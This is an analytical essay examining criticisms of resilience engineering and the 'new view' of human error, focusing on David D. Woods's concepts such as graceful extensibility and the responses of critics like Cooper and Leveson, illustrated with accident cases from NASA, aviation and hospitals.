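# Criticisms of resilience engineering and the "new view" of human error, and David D. Woods's answers

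## What resilience engineering and the new view claim, and Woods's part in them

Resilience engineering is the study and design of an organisation's ability to adapt to disturbances, including ones nobody planned for. The related "new view" of human error holds that when a pilot, nurse or plant operator makes a mistake, accident investigators should go on to examine working conditions rather than stop at the mistake as the cause. Both ideas come from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines and with one another, and have followers in aviation, health care and other hazardous industries.

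David D. Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, helped develop both resilience engineering and the new view. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *David Woods*, he has investigated accidents in aviation, energy, critical care medicine and space operations, and in the 1990s he led studies with NASA on the safety of flight-deck automation. Critics say the ideas are vague, untested and formed without knowledge of what safety engineers already do. Much of that criticism, though, is aimed at the work of Erik Hollnagel, a longtime colleague of Woods whose claims sometimes differ from his.

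### The old view and the new

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch, and managers on the ground had concluded while the shuttle was in orbit that the strike posed no danger to it. An investigator who takes the old view of human error would be nearly finished after finding that the managers had misjudged the danger, and would recommend retraining, replacing or disciplining them. Someone who takes the new view would start by asking why that conclusion looked reasonable to experienced people at the time.

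In his 2006 chapter *How to design a safety organization*, Woods recounts that the board investigating the Columbia accident found that NASA had failed to balance safety against intense production pressure. He calls human error a "red herring" in accidents of this kind, and he also rejects vague root causes such as "communication".

Woods and Cook open *Perspectives on Human Error* with a much older example of the same point. In 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the discrepancy and identified systematic factors that made such observations imprecise. Firing Kinnebrook had not changed those factors, so they would have affected the next assistant too.

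Woods and Richard Cook, a physician and researcher then at the University of Chicago, set out the general argument in a primer for health care, *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (1999). They argue that accidents in complex systems happen only when several small failures coincide, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Many of these failures lie dormant in the organisation long before the accident. Pilots, nurses and controllers work at the "sharp end", in direct contact with the hazardous process. Regulators, administrators and technology suppliers work at the "blunt end" and determine the resources and conflicting incentives that people at the sharp end work with. An inquiry that stops at the person nearest the accident misses all of this, which Woods and Cook call the "second story".

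Their best experimental evidence concerns hindsight. In the typical study, researchers show two groups of judges the same behaviour, telling one group that the episode ended badly and the other that it ended well or neutrally. The judges who know of a bad outcome consistently rate the performance as flawed, even after a warning that the outcome may sway them. This is a good reason to distrust a finding of "human error" made after a crash, but it does not show that the person performed well, or rule out that some people do their jobs badly.

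Authors differ in how far they take the new view beyond that modest reading. Woods and Cook say that the label "human error" should start an investigation. The psychologist Sidney Dekker gave one paper a bolder title, *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*. In it, he treats error as an effect of trouble deeper inside a system and as a judgement people make in hindsight.

### Where the new view came from

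The background is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Hollnagel, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says that it ended the feeling that industrial risk had been mastered and drew attention to a new risk factor, the human operator. Much of the research that followed treated operators as prone to failure and tried to exclude them from safety management as far as possible.

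Jens Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods took a different approach, which became known as cognitive systems engineering. It grew largely out of work on industrial control, especially nuclear power, at a time when computers were making such plants harder to understand. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* explains that the field studies the "joint cognitive system", meaning the people and the machines together. Researchers in this tradition ask how the whole system copes with complexity and what it needs to do so. They treat an operator's slip as information about the system, since it may reveal a problem such as a display that hid the state of a valve.

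*Behind Human Error: Cognitive Systems, Computers, and Hindsight* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a report for an American ergonomics information centre, applied this thinking to accidents. By 1999 Woods and Cook were calling the position the "new look", but Dekker's term, the "new view", is the one that stuck. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, describes how Dekker translated the ideas of cognitive systems engineering in the early 2000s and coined the term. Dekker had used it in the title of a journal article by 2002, and he later joined Woods and Cook in writing the second edition of *Behind Human Error*.

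Soon after coining the term, Dekker began to argue against the legacy of James Reason, the British psychologist whose work on error dominated the 1990s. Le Coze notes that this argument was more radical than any his predecessors had made. Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods's school had also differed from Reason, but in 1999 Woods and Cook still quoted with approval his remark that operators tend to inherit a system's defects. Criticism of Dekker's treatment of Reason therefore does not automatically apply to Woods.

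The new view is older than its name suggests. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure*, Dekker credits Fitts and Jones, who in 1947 tried to understand why pilots' errors made sense in the circumstances. He presents his position as a return to theirs, which most aviation specialists accept in principle but often abandon in practice. So the complaint that the new view contains old ideas would not trouble him much, at least on this point.

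### NASA and the founding of resilience engineering

Resilience engineering has the same origins, but a run of failures at NASA prompted its development. Three space exploration missions failed in 1999, and the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Ohio State University's biography of Woods dates his development of resilience engineering from 2000 to 2003, as part of the response to these accidents. Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021) describes him as an advising investigator on Columbia who "helped found" the field.

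Woods was struck that investigators of the Mars failures and of Columbia had reached much the same diagnosis. NASA was under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper". As such pressure grows, people working hard to meet urgent goals give up tasks that serve long-term goals, including safety, and margins gradually shrink. This is hard to see from inside the organisation because information is scattered across departments, fewer teams check one another's work, and managers keep using an outdated picture of the risk. Each new sign of danger is ambiguous and easy to explain away until the accident happens, after which it looks obvious. Woods calls such an organisation brittle, meaning that it collapses suddenly when events push it to or past the limits of what it can handle. He still told NASA's history this way nearly two decades later, in *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2022).

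He therefore argued that an organisation should keep questioning its own model of the risks. He compared this to the way skilled weather forecasters come to work looking for the "problem of the day" and investigate small discrepancies that usually turn out not to matter. Less skilled forecasters wait for a problem to appear.

Congressional staff who were checking NASA's plans for a reformed safety office then asked Woods how to design a safety organisation that did this. He says the question caught him "completely off guard", but he accepted it as a fair test, since anyone claiming a practical advance in safety management should be able to specify such a design. His answer was an office that is independent, involved, informed and informative. It would have its own funding and a leadership chosen outside the normal chain of command, but it would also take part in everyday decisions such as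 granting waivers and reviewing readiness. It would know how work is really done and use that knowledge to direct investment to weak spots. Woods says these requirements conflict. An office that is only independent pours "cold water" on production but has no answer, only an "empty gun", when line managers ask what they should do instead.

For support he turned to Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation, which found that people can manage a shared resource well through several overlapping centres of authority, and that command from above works poorly. He suggests that safety margins may be a shared resource of this kind. The analogy makes the design plausible, but it cannot show whether an organisation built this way has fewer accidents.

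The chapter appeared in the field's founding volume, *Resilience engineering* (2006), which Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson edited. In the book's *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel complain that hindsight has dominated efforts to improve safety in both research and practice, with companies acting on the last accident. The publisher's description of the book presents the alternative as an ability to anticipate how risk is changing before harm occurs.

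Nancy Leveson, the book's third editor and an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later became the most forceful engineering critic of Hollnagel's work. Co-editing the book did not commit her to every chapter, but she knew the programme from its beginning, so her criticism should not be put down to unfamiliarity. The field continued without her and became what Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, calls a school of its own, with Hollnagel, Woods and Dekker among the people who developed it.

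### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel then distinguished two conceptions of safety, and this distinction became the critics' main target. Hollnagel (2017) writes in *Health Care* that people usually call a system safe if as little as possible goes wrong in it. He named this conception Safety-I and contrasted it with Safety-II, in which a system is safe if as much as possible goes right.

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), describes Safety-I as a search for the components that failed, including people, who are seen mostly as a liability. The search rests on the assumption that success and failure have different causes. In this view, things go right when people and machines function as designed, and wrong when something malfunctions or someone fails to comply. Safety-II drops that assumption and traces both outcomes to the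 same adjustments, which usually bring success but occasionally bring failure. Hollnagel writes, in a passage that Safety+Health quotes, that systems work "because people are able to adjust what they do to match the ...".

If a hospital ward gives a thousand doses of medicine and gets one wrong, a Safety-I investigator studies the error, while a Safety-II investigator studies how the nurses got the other 999 right despite interruptions, look-alike packaging and a colleague off sick, because that will probably help explain the error. Woods and Cook had already written in 1999 that people at the sharp end "actively create safety", so this part of Safety-II is close to Woods's position. Hollnagel, however, is the one who defined safety by what goes right and characterized everyone else's practice as Safety-I.

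The idea has spread despite its critics. In Woltjer and Bergström's *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety* (2026), Bram Couteaux and Anthony Smoker counted the journal articles with "Safety-II" in the title or abstract and found 12 for 2012 and 100 for 2025. These counts measure interest in the idea, and some of the articles attack it.

### One label, several programmes

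By the 2020s, "new view" could mean almost any of this. Carsten Busch, in the same collection from Woltjer and Bergström, calls it a loose term and applies it to resilience engineering, Safety-II, Dekker's "Safety Differently" and Human and Organisational Performance, a workplace safety approach popular with practitioners. He says they share traits such as an interest in complexity and context, a belief that safety emerges from a whole system, and a refusal to count human error as a cause. Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020; journal issue 2022) groups three approaches, including Safety Differently, as "New-View" in order to criticise them. Safety+Health treats "new view" as another name for Safety-II. The review *State of science* is more careful and mentions two movements side by side, Dekker's from the old view to the new and Hollnagel's from Safety-I to Safety-II.

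Hollnagel himself may not like such pairings. When the training company behind Vector Solutions' *New Safety Guide* discussed that title with him, he suggested something like "No Safety", after his article "The NO View of 'Human Error'".

Le Coze attributes the confusion to several research programmes that descend from cognitive systems engineering and share one label. He names resilience engineering, Safety-II, Safety Differently, and Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, which concerns how systems stretch when unexpected events challenge their limits. He distinguishes a methodological, a formal and a critical programme among the thinkers involved, and finds three versions of the "new view" in Dekker's writings alone, each of them eclectic.

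Distinguishing the three kinds of programme is useful because they have to meet different standards. A method succeeds if the people who use it find things that others miss. A formal theory needs propositions that are clear enough to be shown wrong. A critique of existing practice must describe that practice accurately. An objection can therefore defeat one programme and be irrelevant to another, and critics who write "the new view claims" usually don't specify whose claim they mean.

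The main objections concern concepts, engineering and evidence. Cooper says that Hollnagel keeps changing the definition of Safety-II, and that the concept is untenable in any case because resilience is not a property of systems. Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to at least 70 years of safety engineering, in which engineers have worked to design hazards out. Cooper also says that the whole New-View family, including Woods's resilience engineering, has no peer-reviewed evidence of any effect on occupational safety and health.

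## Theory: are the concepts too vague?

Researchers trying to advance resilience engineering complained about its vocabulary five years before Cooper did. In *A systematic literature review of resilience engineering*, Righi, Saurin and Wachs (2015) surveyed 237 studies from 2006 to 2014 and classed 52% as theory, but their agenda for the field still included "refining key constructs". According to Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes*, Righi and colleagues listed nine words that needed defining, including flexibility, adaptation, improvisation and robustness, and argued that the lack of clear definitions hampers field research.

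Suppose a nurse borrows an infusion pump from the next ward. If one observer records this as flexibility and another as improvisation, researchers can't combine their counts or tell whether two hospitals really differ.

Cooper goes further and calls the concept "nebulous". He suggests this is partly because people discuss resilience in organisational, social, economic and engineering settings, each with several competing definitions, and nobody has settled where occupational safety belongs among them. He also objects that the Latin root of "resilience" means to bounce back, whereas Hollnagel defines Safety-II as an ability to succeed under expected and unexpected conditions alike, with no mention of bouncing back. This argument is weak because technical terms often drift from their Latin roots. Cooper makes a better point when he objects that an "ability to succeed" describes a means of reaching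 a goal and leaves safety itself undefined. But this is Hollnagel's definition, and Woods does not start from it.

### Four meanings of resilience

Woods agreed with much of the diagnosis. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, called the concept "hyper-popular", observed that proposed definitions were flourishing, and set out to clarify the technical meanings. The paper appeared in the same journal volume as the review by Righi and colleagues, so it is unlikely to be a reply to them. Woods sorted the uses of the word into four groups:

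- rebound, or recovery from a trauma and return to normal;
- robustness, the ability to withstand disturbances that designers anticipated and modelled;
- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges the system's limits;
- sustained adaptability, the ability to go on adapting over many cycles of change, which Woods attributes to the way a network is built.

These four meanings of resilience would lead researchers to study different things at, say, a hospital in a flood zone. A researcher who takes resilience to mean rebound would measure how long the hospital needs to reopen after a flood. One who takes it to mean robustness would check how high the water can rise before the barriers and generators fail. Once the water passes that height, someone studying graceful extensibility would watch where the staff find beds, which tasks they drop and who is allowed to decide.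 Sustained adaptability would take years to study, because the question is whether the hospital can keep changing as its patients, budget and climate change. The same hospital could do well on one of these and badly on another.

Woods considers rebound and robustness insufficient. He argues in a 2018 chapter, *Resilience is a Verb*, that recovery becomes visible only after a disruption, but the capacities that make it possible must exist beforehand. Robustness helps only with disturbances that somebody anticipated. Woods cites Carlson and Doyle, who described complex systems as robust to what their designers planned for "yet fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". They found that tuning a system for expected disturbances tends to produce this fragility, so an organisation can become more robust and more brittle at the same time.

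According to *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare*, a study of the COVID-19 response in Australia and Canada, Woods also judged that graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability had done more to advance theory and practice than the other two. His own research is on those two, so his judgment needs some independent support. Even if he is right, the other concepts can still be useful in practice, as with the barriers that protect a hospital in a flood zone.

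Cooper mentions the four concepts while describing "definitional confusion" in the field, and concludes that resilience engineering is still in its infancy. The confusion was real, but Woods wrote the paper to separate the four meanings of "resilience" and asked researchers to specify which one they were using, so the paper is not an example of that confusion.

Cooper would have a better case if he said that later writers did not adopt the sorting. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a guide to terms for critical infrastructure, cites Woods's paper but lists sustained adaptability as a synonym of flexibility. In a deliberate departure from Woods, it also treats graceful extensibility as one aspect of adaptive capacity, whereas he presents it as a way of understanding resilience itself. Scharte (2024) wrote in *The need for general adaptive capacity* that the relations between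 resilience, complexity and adaptive capacity still needed more thorough theoretical analysis.

Cooper objected that resilience is not a property of systems. Woods had already said something similar in his 2018 chapter, where he complains that people see resilience as "something a system has", when the word refers to capabilities for future action. However, he also says that adaptive capacity exists before anyone calls on it. That makes it a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Dispositions are properties, and engineers routinely study them by loading things until they bend or break. So Woods cannot avoid talking about properties by calling resilience a verb, but Cooper's objection does not make the concept untenable either.

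### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, explains that he needed a new term because so many people were already using "resilience" for other things. He chose "graceful extensibility", which combines "graceful degradation", the gradual loss of function in a failing system, with "extensibility", the practice of designing software so that programmers can add to it later without rebuilding it.

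Some readers doubt that the field needed another term. One commenter on the software blog Surfing Complexity says graceful extensibility is exactly what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls antifragility. The ideas are similar, but Taleb's antifragile system benefits from disorder, whereas a hospital that expands its capacity to cope with a flood may be no better off afterwards.

In 2018 Woods built a theory around the term. It starts from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change continues. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) concedes that these sound "banal" at first, but argues that system designers often fail to account for them.

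In the theory, the world is a network of "units of adaptive behavior". A unit can be a person, a team, a company or a network of companies, as long as it can change how it acts in response to events. A unit's "capacity for maneuver" is the part of its range of responses that it has not yet used up. When none is left, the unit is saturated.

Woods then states ten "proto-theorems", which *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces in full. The first three concern the risk of saturation. Every unit's ability to adapt has limits, and their exact location is uncertain. Events beyond those limits will keep happening, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle. Every unit therefore needs some way to extend its ability to adapt when demands threaten to exhaust that ability.

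In an invented example, a fire commander has six crews and has committed four. The fire is spreading, so she needs another crew every five minutes: a fifth at minute 5, a sixth at minute 10 and a seventh at minute 15. Help from the next district takes ten minutes to arrive. If she calls for it when she commits her sixth crew, at minute 10, it arrives at minute 20, five minutes after she needed a seventh. If she calls at minute 5, while one crew is still idle, it arrives at minute 15, just in time.

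When the commander should call for help depends on how often the fire requires another crew, as well as on how many crews are idle. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands will require. If she has R idle crews just after committing one, and needs another every g minutes, she will first run short after (R + 1) × g minutes. She has to call while that is at least as long as help takes to arrive. At minute 5 she has (1 + 1) × 5 = 10 minutes, which is exactly as long as help takes. If the fire required a new crew every four minutes, she would have only eight minutes with one idle crew, and the same call would come too late.

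Woods calls this kind of failure decompensation, which happens when demands grow faster than the unit can organise its responses. He and Matthieu Branlat had described it in 2011, illustrating it with urban firefighting, along with two other ways adaptive systems break down.

The next three proto-theorems are about networks. No unit can manage the risk of saturation alone, so units have to coordinate. Neighbours can monitor a struggling unit and increase or reduce its capacity. As neighbours pursue their own goals, they also change the pressures on the unit, which then has to look for a new balance among its own goals.

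In the fire example, the chief of the next district might hear the radio traffic and send crews before anyone asks, which would leave fewer to protect the chief's own district. Woods calls such help reciprocity when the helper trusts that the other unit will return it. But if the city judges the chief only on response times in that chief's district, the crews will probably stay there. This would be the second kind of breakdown, working at cross-purposes, in which each unit does what makes sense locally but the whole system suffers.

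The last four are about constraints that units have to work around. The most important distinguishes base capacity, which a unit uses in familiar conditions far from saturation, from the extended capacity it needs close to saturation. Both consume resources, so investing in one leaves less for the other. A city that cuts idle fire crews saves money on ordinary days, but its fire service is less able to extend its capacity on a bad day.

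The other three concern knowledge. Every unit sees from its own local position, and none can see everything. Any single viewpoint hides some things, but comparing several helps. Units also misjudge their own and each other's capacity, so they have to keep checking it. The third kind of breakdown is getting stuck in an outdated approach, as when a commander still expects help in ten minutes even though the bridge between the districts has closed.

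Stretching also strains people, which a count of crews doesn't measure. *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19* connects Woods's account with what Wears and Hettinger called the "tragedy of adaptability". During the pandemic, hospitals relied on front-line staff to make one short-term adaptation after another until many were physically and emotionally exhausted. The theory partly allows for this, since Woods says that adapting takes more effort as capacity runs out. But a manager who knew only that graceful extensibility is good might see the staff coping and not notice that they were wearing out.

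### Are the proto-theorems derived or asserted?

The word "theorem" suggests that Woods derives the ten statements from his two assumptions, and eight of them do contain "therefore" in the wording that Moerman and colleagues reproduce. The first follows fairly easily, because if resources are finite and adapting uses them, the ability to adapt is finite. The second, that events *will* exceed every unit's limits, is harder to derive. Tides change all the time, yet a high enough harbour wall might hold back every one. To reach his conclusion, Woods needs a further premise, that change sooner or later outgrows any fixed range. This premise is plausible for hospitals and airlines, but he would have to support it with evidence.

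The claim that units perform differently near saturation needs evidence too. Finite resources alone don't imply it, since a car runs as well on its last litre of petrol as on a full tank. Woods has such evidence, including Cook's study of how intensive-care staff cope when beds run short.

The claim that no unit can manage the risk of saturation alone has a different problem. Woods says it holds at any level or scope, and he counts networks as units. So the two fire districts together cannot rule out saturation either, nor can the whole country's fire services. Woods would probably accept this, because he thinks no system escapes surprise. But then coordination only makes collapse less likely, and the theory does not specify by how much.

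It seems fairer to read the proto-theorems as generalisations from case studies, arranged in a sensible order, than as results derived from two axioms. Woods says the properties behind graceful extensibility emerged from studies of people adapting to surprises. By using the prefix "proto", he concedes that they are not full theorems, and Moerman and colleagues note that he said they needed further empirical testing.

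Some of the definitions also depend on each other. In the 2016 paper, Woods first gives his usual description of brittleness as a sudden collapse. He later offers a "more actionable" definition of it as insufficient graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. But he also defines graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, so the second definition is circular on its own.

The first definition avoids the circularity, because an observer can record how quickly performance falls. But the two definitions can disagree about the same case. A fire service with every crew committed is at its limit, yet its results might get worse only gradually as the fire spreads. It would then not be brittle by the first definition, though it probably would be by the second.

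### What would count against the theory

Some of the proto-theorems are almost impossible to refute. Thirty quiet years at a chemical plant would not contradict the claim that surprises will occur, because Woods sets no deadline. It is also tempting to apply the labels after a crisis, by saying that the organisations that survived had graceful extensibility and those that collapsed lacked it. To test the theory, someone would have to estimate an organisation's remaining capacity before a crisis and then check whether the estimate predicted the outcome.

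The person doing this would also have to say what counts as the system. Surfing Complexity describes software failures that nobody designed for, in which engineers improvise by redirecting traffic or adding servers until the service recovers. The system failed if it consists only of the software, but it extended itself gracefully if it includes the engineers. The theory permits either description, so two researchers could report opposite results from the same event unless they agreed on the boundary in advance.

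The claim about base and extended capacity is easier to test. It implies that organisations that become more efficient in ordinary conditions should lose some of their ability to stretch. Researchers could look for hospitals that cut costs and also coped better with sudden surges of patients. Enough such cases would count against the claim, though Woods qualifies it by saying that the loss occurs when an organisation improves its base capacity "in isolation".

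Testing even this claim requires measurement, and the theory offers little help with that. Saturation is a term from control engineering, where it can have an obvious unit. An aircraft's rudder, for example, can turn only so many degrees, and at that limit the autopilot can't turn it any further. Woods tells researchers to measure how close a system is to saturating its capacity for maneuver, and he cites a flight-control algorithm as a way to apply the idea. But he gives no equivalent unit for a hospital ward or a safety office, and no threshold at which its managers should worry. Woods and Wreathall try to get closer to a measure with their stress-strain model, which they borrowed from materials science.

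The fire example had clear answers because it specified everything the theory leaves open: interchangeable crews, a known rate of growth and a fixed travel time. With these known, the commander's problem was not much of a surprise, and better planning would have solved it. Graceful extensibility would matter more if the bridge closed while help was on its way and she had to give up one building to save two others. The theory has no formula for calculating how much capacity she would have left in that situation.

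Moerman and colleagues had the same problem when they tested the theory on a Dutch-Belgian high-speed train, the V250. It entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, several years late. The operators withdrew every train on 17 January 2013, after one lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down. The researchers coded 430 items from reports, videos and internal memos, narrowed these to 176, and compared them with 24 patterns drawn from the ten proto-theorems. They found matches for 21 and concluded that the case supported most of the theory.

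The three patterns they did not fully find are among the most distinctive in the theory: capacity for maneuver itself, which they say "currently lacks measurability"; the idea that risk depends on how much of that capacity an organisation has used and how much it has left; and the distinction between base and extended capacity. Much of what they did find, such as conflicting goals, overconfidence and poor coordination between companies, would be familiar to anyone who had read about a failed engineering project.

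They were also generous in what they counted as a match. They scored the pattern about managing the risk of saturation as observed, although they noted that the railway practised traditional risk management, which did not reflect the risk of saturation as Woods means it. They took the companies' poor coordination as support for the claim that units need to coordinate. Because they chose the case for its failure, they could not compare it with a successful introduction, and Woods wants the theory to explain the contrast between success and failure. They acknowledge that one researcher did all the coding and that they considered no rival theory.

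Their study is therefore weak support for the theory but useful evidence about its vagueness. With the full list of proto-theorems and a large archive, they could recognise most of the general statements but could not find capacity for maneuver, the quantity the theory depends on. They still advise railways to adopt it as a performance indicator, without explaining how to calculate it. Woods has kept the concept too, and his slides for a seminar in Norway describe it as "Adapting ahead of approach to saturation" (Woods, 2025). This is good advice for the fire commander, but it still doesn't provide a unit of measurement.

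## Accidents and engineering practice: Leveson's criticism and the dispute over human error

The new view of human error grew out of accident cases, and its supporters still argue from them. Woods and Cook, for example, cite the crash of an airliner at Dryden, Ontario, after its captain tried to take off with ice on the wings. People at first blamed the captain, who seemed to have ignored obvious dangers.

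The flight could carry all its passengers or enough fuel to reach its destination, but not both. The captain decided to leave passengers behind and fly direct. His airline overruled him and had him take less fuel and refuel at Dryden, where freezing rain began to fall. He had to keep an engine running on the ground because the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was out of order and the airport had no equipment for restarting a jet. But safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. If he stayed, he would strand a full plane, lose the airline money and risk sanctions. A public inquiry's four-volume report, published in 1992, explained how the airline, its parent company and the regulator had helped to put him in this position.

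### Hindsight bias and local rationality

To explain the captain's decision, the investigators reconstructed the situation as he had seen it. This method is based on the idea that people act sensibly given what they know, what they are paying attention to and what they want to achieve at the time. Woods and Cook call this local rationality, and they adapted it from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Simon argued that nobody has the time or mental capacity to consider everything relevant to a decision. A person may know a fact but fail to recall it under pressure, or may concentrate on one problem while another gets worse. The captain's main difficulty was that his goals conflicted.

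Hindsight makes such difficulties hard to see. Experiments show that people criticise the same decision more harshly after a bad result, which psychologists call outcome bias. Hindsight bias is a related mistake about probability. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff first reported in 1975, participants read about an event and estimated how likely several possible outcomes had been. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when the researchers told them to ignore it. People also overestimated what others had known beforehand and misremembered what they had known themselves. An investigator who knows that the plane crashed will therefore tend to think that the captain should have seen it coming.

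Local rationality also has a weakness, because an investigator can make almost any action look sensible by crediting the person with suitable beliefs and goals. The investigator therefore needs evidence of those beliefs and goals besides the action itself. At Dryden, such evidence included the missing equipment and the airline's decision about the fuel.

Fitts and Jones's 1947 work is better evidence for the new view, because it led to a remedy. They found that pilots quite often misread certain instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when busy, and linked these mistakes to particular features of the cockpit. According to Woods and Cook, redesigning the displays and controls changed how pilots performed.

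### Does the new view excuse people?

Cooper thinks this reasoning goes too far. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, he lists a refusal to accept that people can be a problem as one of the New View's common propositions. He also says its supporters seem to assume that front-line staff will always act safely, even without procedures. If that were true, he argues, hardly any organisation would ever have had a serious accident. He regards accountability as an integral part of any organisation.

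Cooper cites Conklin, Dekker and Gantt, but not Woods, for the refusal to see people as a problem. Woods and Cook accept that people can perform badly. They describe teams that become fixated on a wrong diagnosis, and call a team fixated only if it had access to cues that could have changed its members' minds. They also report a flight simulator study in which the less effective crews did not look ahead and tended to trade one problem for another. They object, as in the case of the dismissed astronomer's assistant, to the belief that removing or punishing such people solves the problem, and add that punishment may worsen some of the underlying conditions.

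This argument is about preventing future accidents, and it leaves open whether anyone deserves discipline for a past one. If a surgeon with an exhausting schedule operates while drunk, the hospital should probably change the schedule, but it should also stop the surgeon from operating. Woods (2005) acknowledged the tension in the title of a law review article, *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety*, which he wrote for a symposium on reforming medical malpractice law.

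His later work also treats accountability as something organisations can assign to the wrong people. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) complain that hazard forms for individual tasks can shift accountability from managers to front-line workers. They want workers to use their judgement without fear of reprisal. But they also want safety professionals to decide which local practices to support and which to undermine, and sometimes to insist on compliance, which suggests they don't think front-line staff are always right.

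So Cooper's charge does not fit Woods well, though it does identify a practical gap. Managers need a rule for deciding when discipline is fair, and explaining why people err doesn't give them one.

### Leveson on Safety-I and "things that go right"

Leveson's main complaint, based on her 40 years of work on safety, is that Safety-I misdescribes what engineers do. She calls Safety-I a "strawman" and points out that Hollnagel gives almost no examples or citations for the beliefs he attributes to engineers. He suggests, for instance, that engineers want operators to behave like machines. She replies that engineers keep people in systems because people can deal with events the designers did not foresee. In a 2026 version of the argument about health care, Leveson adds that hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before introducing infection controls.

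Leveson concedes that engineers commonly explain accidents as a linear chain of failures, and that some employers in workplace safety expect people simply to follow procedures. She sets the second point aside because she considers workplace safety an almost totally different field from the safety of products and systems such as aircraft.

But many of the people who adopt Safety-II work in that field. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, in which large majorities reported checking compliance, writing procedures and investigating accidents. Most also assessed workplace risks, so they were not purely reactive. The survey supports the claim that compliance takes up much of a typical safety professional's job, but it does not support Hollnagel's description of safety engineering, and on that point Leveson seems right.

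Her second objection is to the definition of Safety-II as a state in which as many things as possible go right. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day. The number of things that go right can therefore rise along with the number that go wrong, so a safety engineer can't infer from an increase in the first whether the second has changed.

Hollnagel also writes that it is more important "that things go right than that things do not go wrong". Leveson argues that this is false if "right" covers any result that someone wants, because meeting the quota would then matter more than preventing the pollution. If "right" means that no accident happens, she argues, the statement is empty because it compares avoiding accidents with itself.

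A count of what goes right would also barely change when safety improved greatly. Cooper gives figures for 2019, when 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. Halving the deaths would have raised the share of workers who did not die this way from 99.996% to 99.998%. Hollnagel could answer that he wants people to study how work succeeds, not just count successes, but he would still have to define success.

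Leveson's third objection is that people learn little from success about the limits of safe operation. Hospital staff used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The machine had a design flaw, and the way operators used it had changed over time. Similarly, a worker who skips a step and comes to no harm may conclude that the step was unnecessary, when the conditions that make it necessary haven't occurred yet.

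### The nurse and the missing medication

Despite these objections, Leveson investigates accidents much as Woods does. In one of her cases, a nurse did not give a patient a required medication before surgery, and the patient came to harm. Leveson says a traditional analysis would treat the nurse's omission as the root cause.

The surgical procedure was new to the hospital. The nurse had never given the medication in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. This procedure required it, but nobody told her. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse before surgery did not cover the medication, and the electronic health record did not specify who was responsible for giving it. Everyone thought somebody else was giving it, and the hospital had no procedure for checking. Investigators applied Leveson's method only after the same thing had happened three times.

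She uses the case to argue for changes to the handover, the record system and the way the hospital introduces new procedures. Woods and Cook could have used the same case to support their own views. Like them, she rejects both blame and the idea of a single root cause, and she credits Dekker with the point that investigators need to understand why a hazardous action made sense to the person who took it.

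It also weakens one of her objections to Hollnagel. She says she can't imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since they already know that. But explaining the nurse's omission requires knowing how she normally prepared patients and why that had worked until then. The hospital evidently did not know this well enough to prevent the second and third cases.

On human error, Leveson is closer to Woods than to Cooper. She considers workplace safety one of the fields least successful at reducing accidents, and attributes this to its focus on workers' behaviour. Cooper calls behaviour-based safety, in which colleagues observe and correct how people work, one of the most successful approaches in the history of safety science. Both can be cited against the new view, but they disagree about what to do instead.

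### Safety-III: designing systems so that people can adapt

Leveson's own approach, Safety-III, starts from hazards, the states of a system that can lead to a loss. Engineers first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses are unacceptable, then work out how each hazard could arise and, if possible, eliminate it. Hospitals, for example, can use oxygen, medication and feeding tubes whose connectors do not fit one another. If that is impractical, engineers try to make wrong connections less likely or, failing that, to catch them before they do serious harm.

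Leveson's approach differs from older safety engineering mainly in its theory of causes. She treats an accident as a failure to control hazards, and looks for the reasons in the instructions and feedback that pass between regulators, managers, operators and machines. A system can be dangerous even when every component works as intended, as in the hospital where everyone was waiting for someone else to give the medication.

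She agrees with Hollnagel that people should be able to adapt, but says that three features of the design determine whether they can:

- people must be able to tell that the system has entered a hazardous state;
- they must get accurate information about it in time to act;
- they must have some means of intervening.

In some aviation incidents, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilots learned of the problem only then, with too little time to diagnose it. They had the controls they needed, but the design gave them no earlier warning.

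Leveson's main example is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost both their instruments and their means of control. She describes them as potentially resilient people whom the design prevented from acting effectively. She wrongly says that the flood stopped them from shutting down the nuclear reaction. The reactors had already shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the plant then lost the ability to cool them. Cooling also depended on power, so the example still supports her point.

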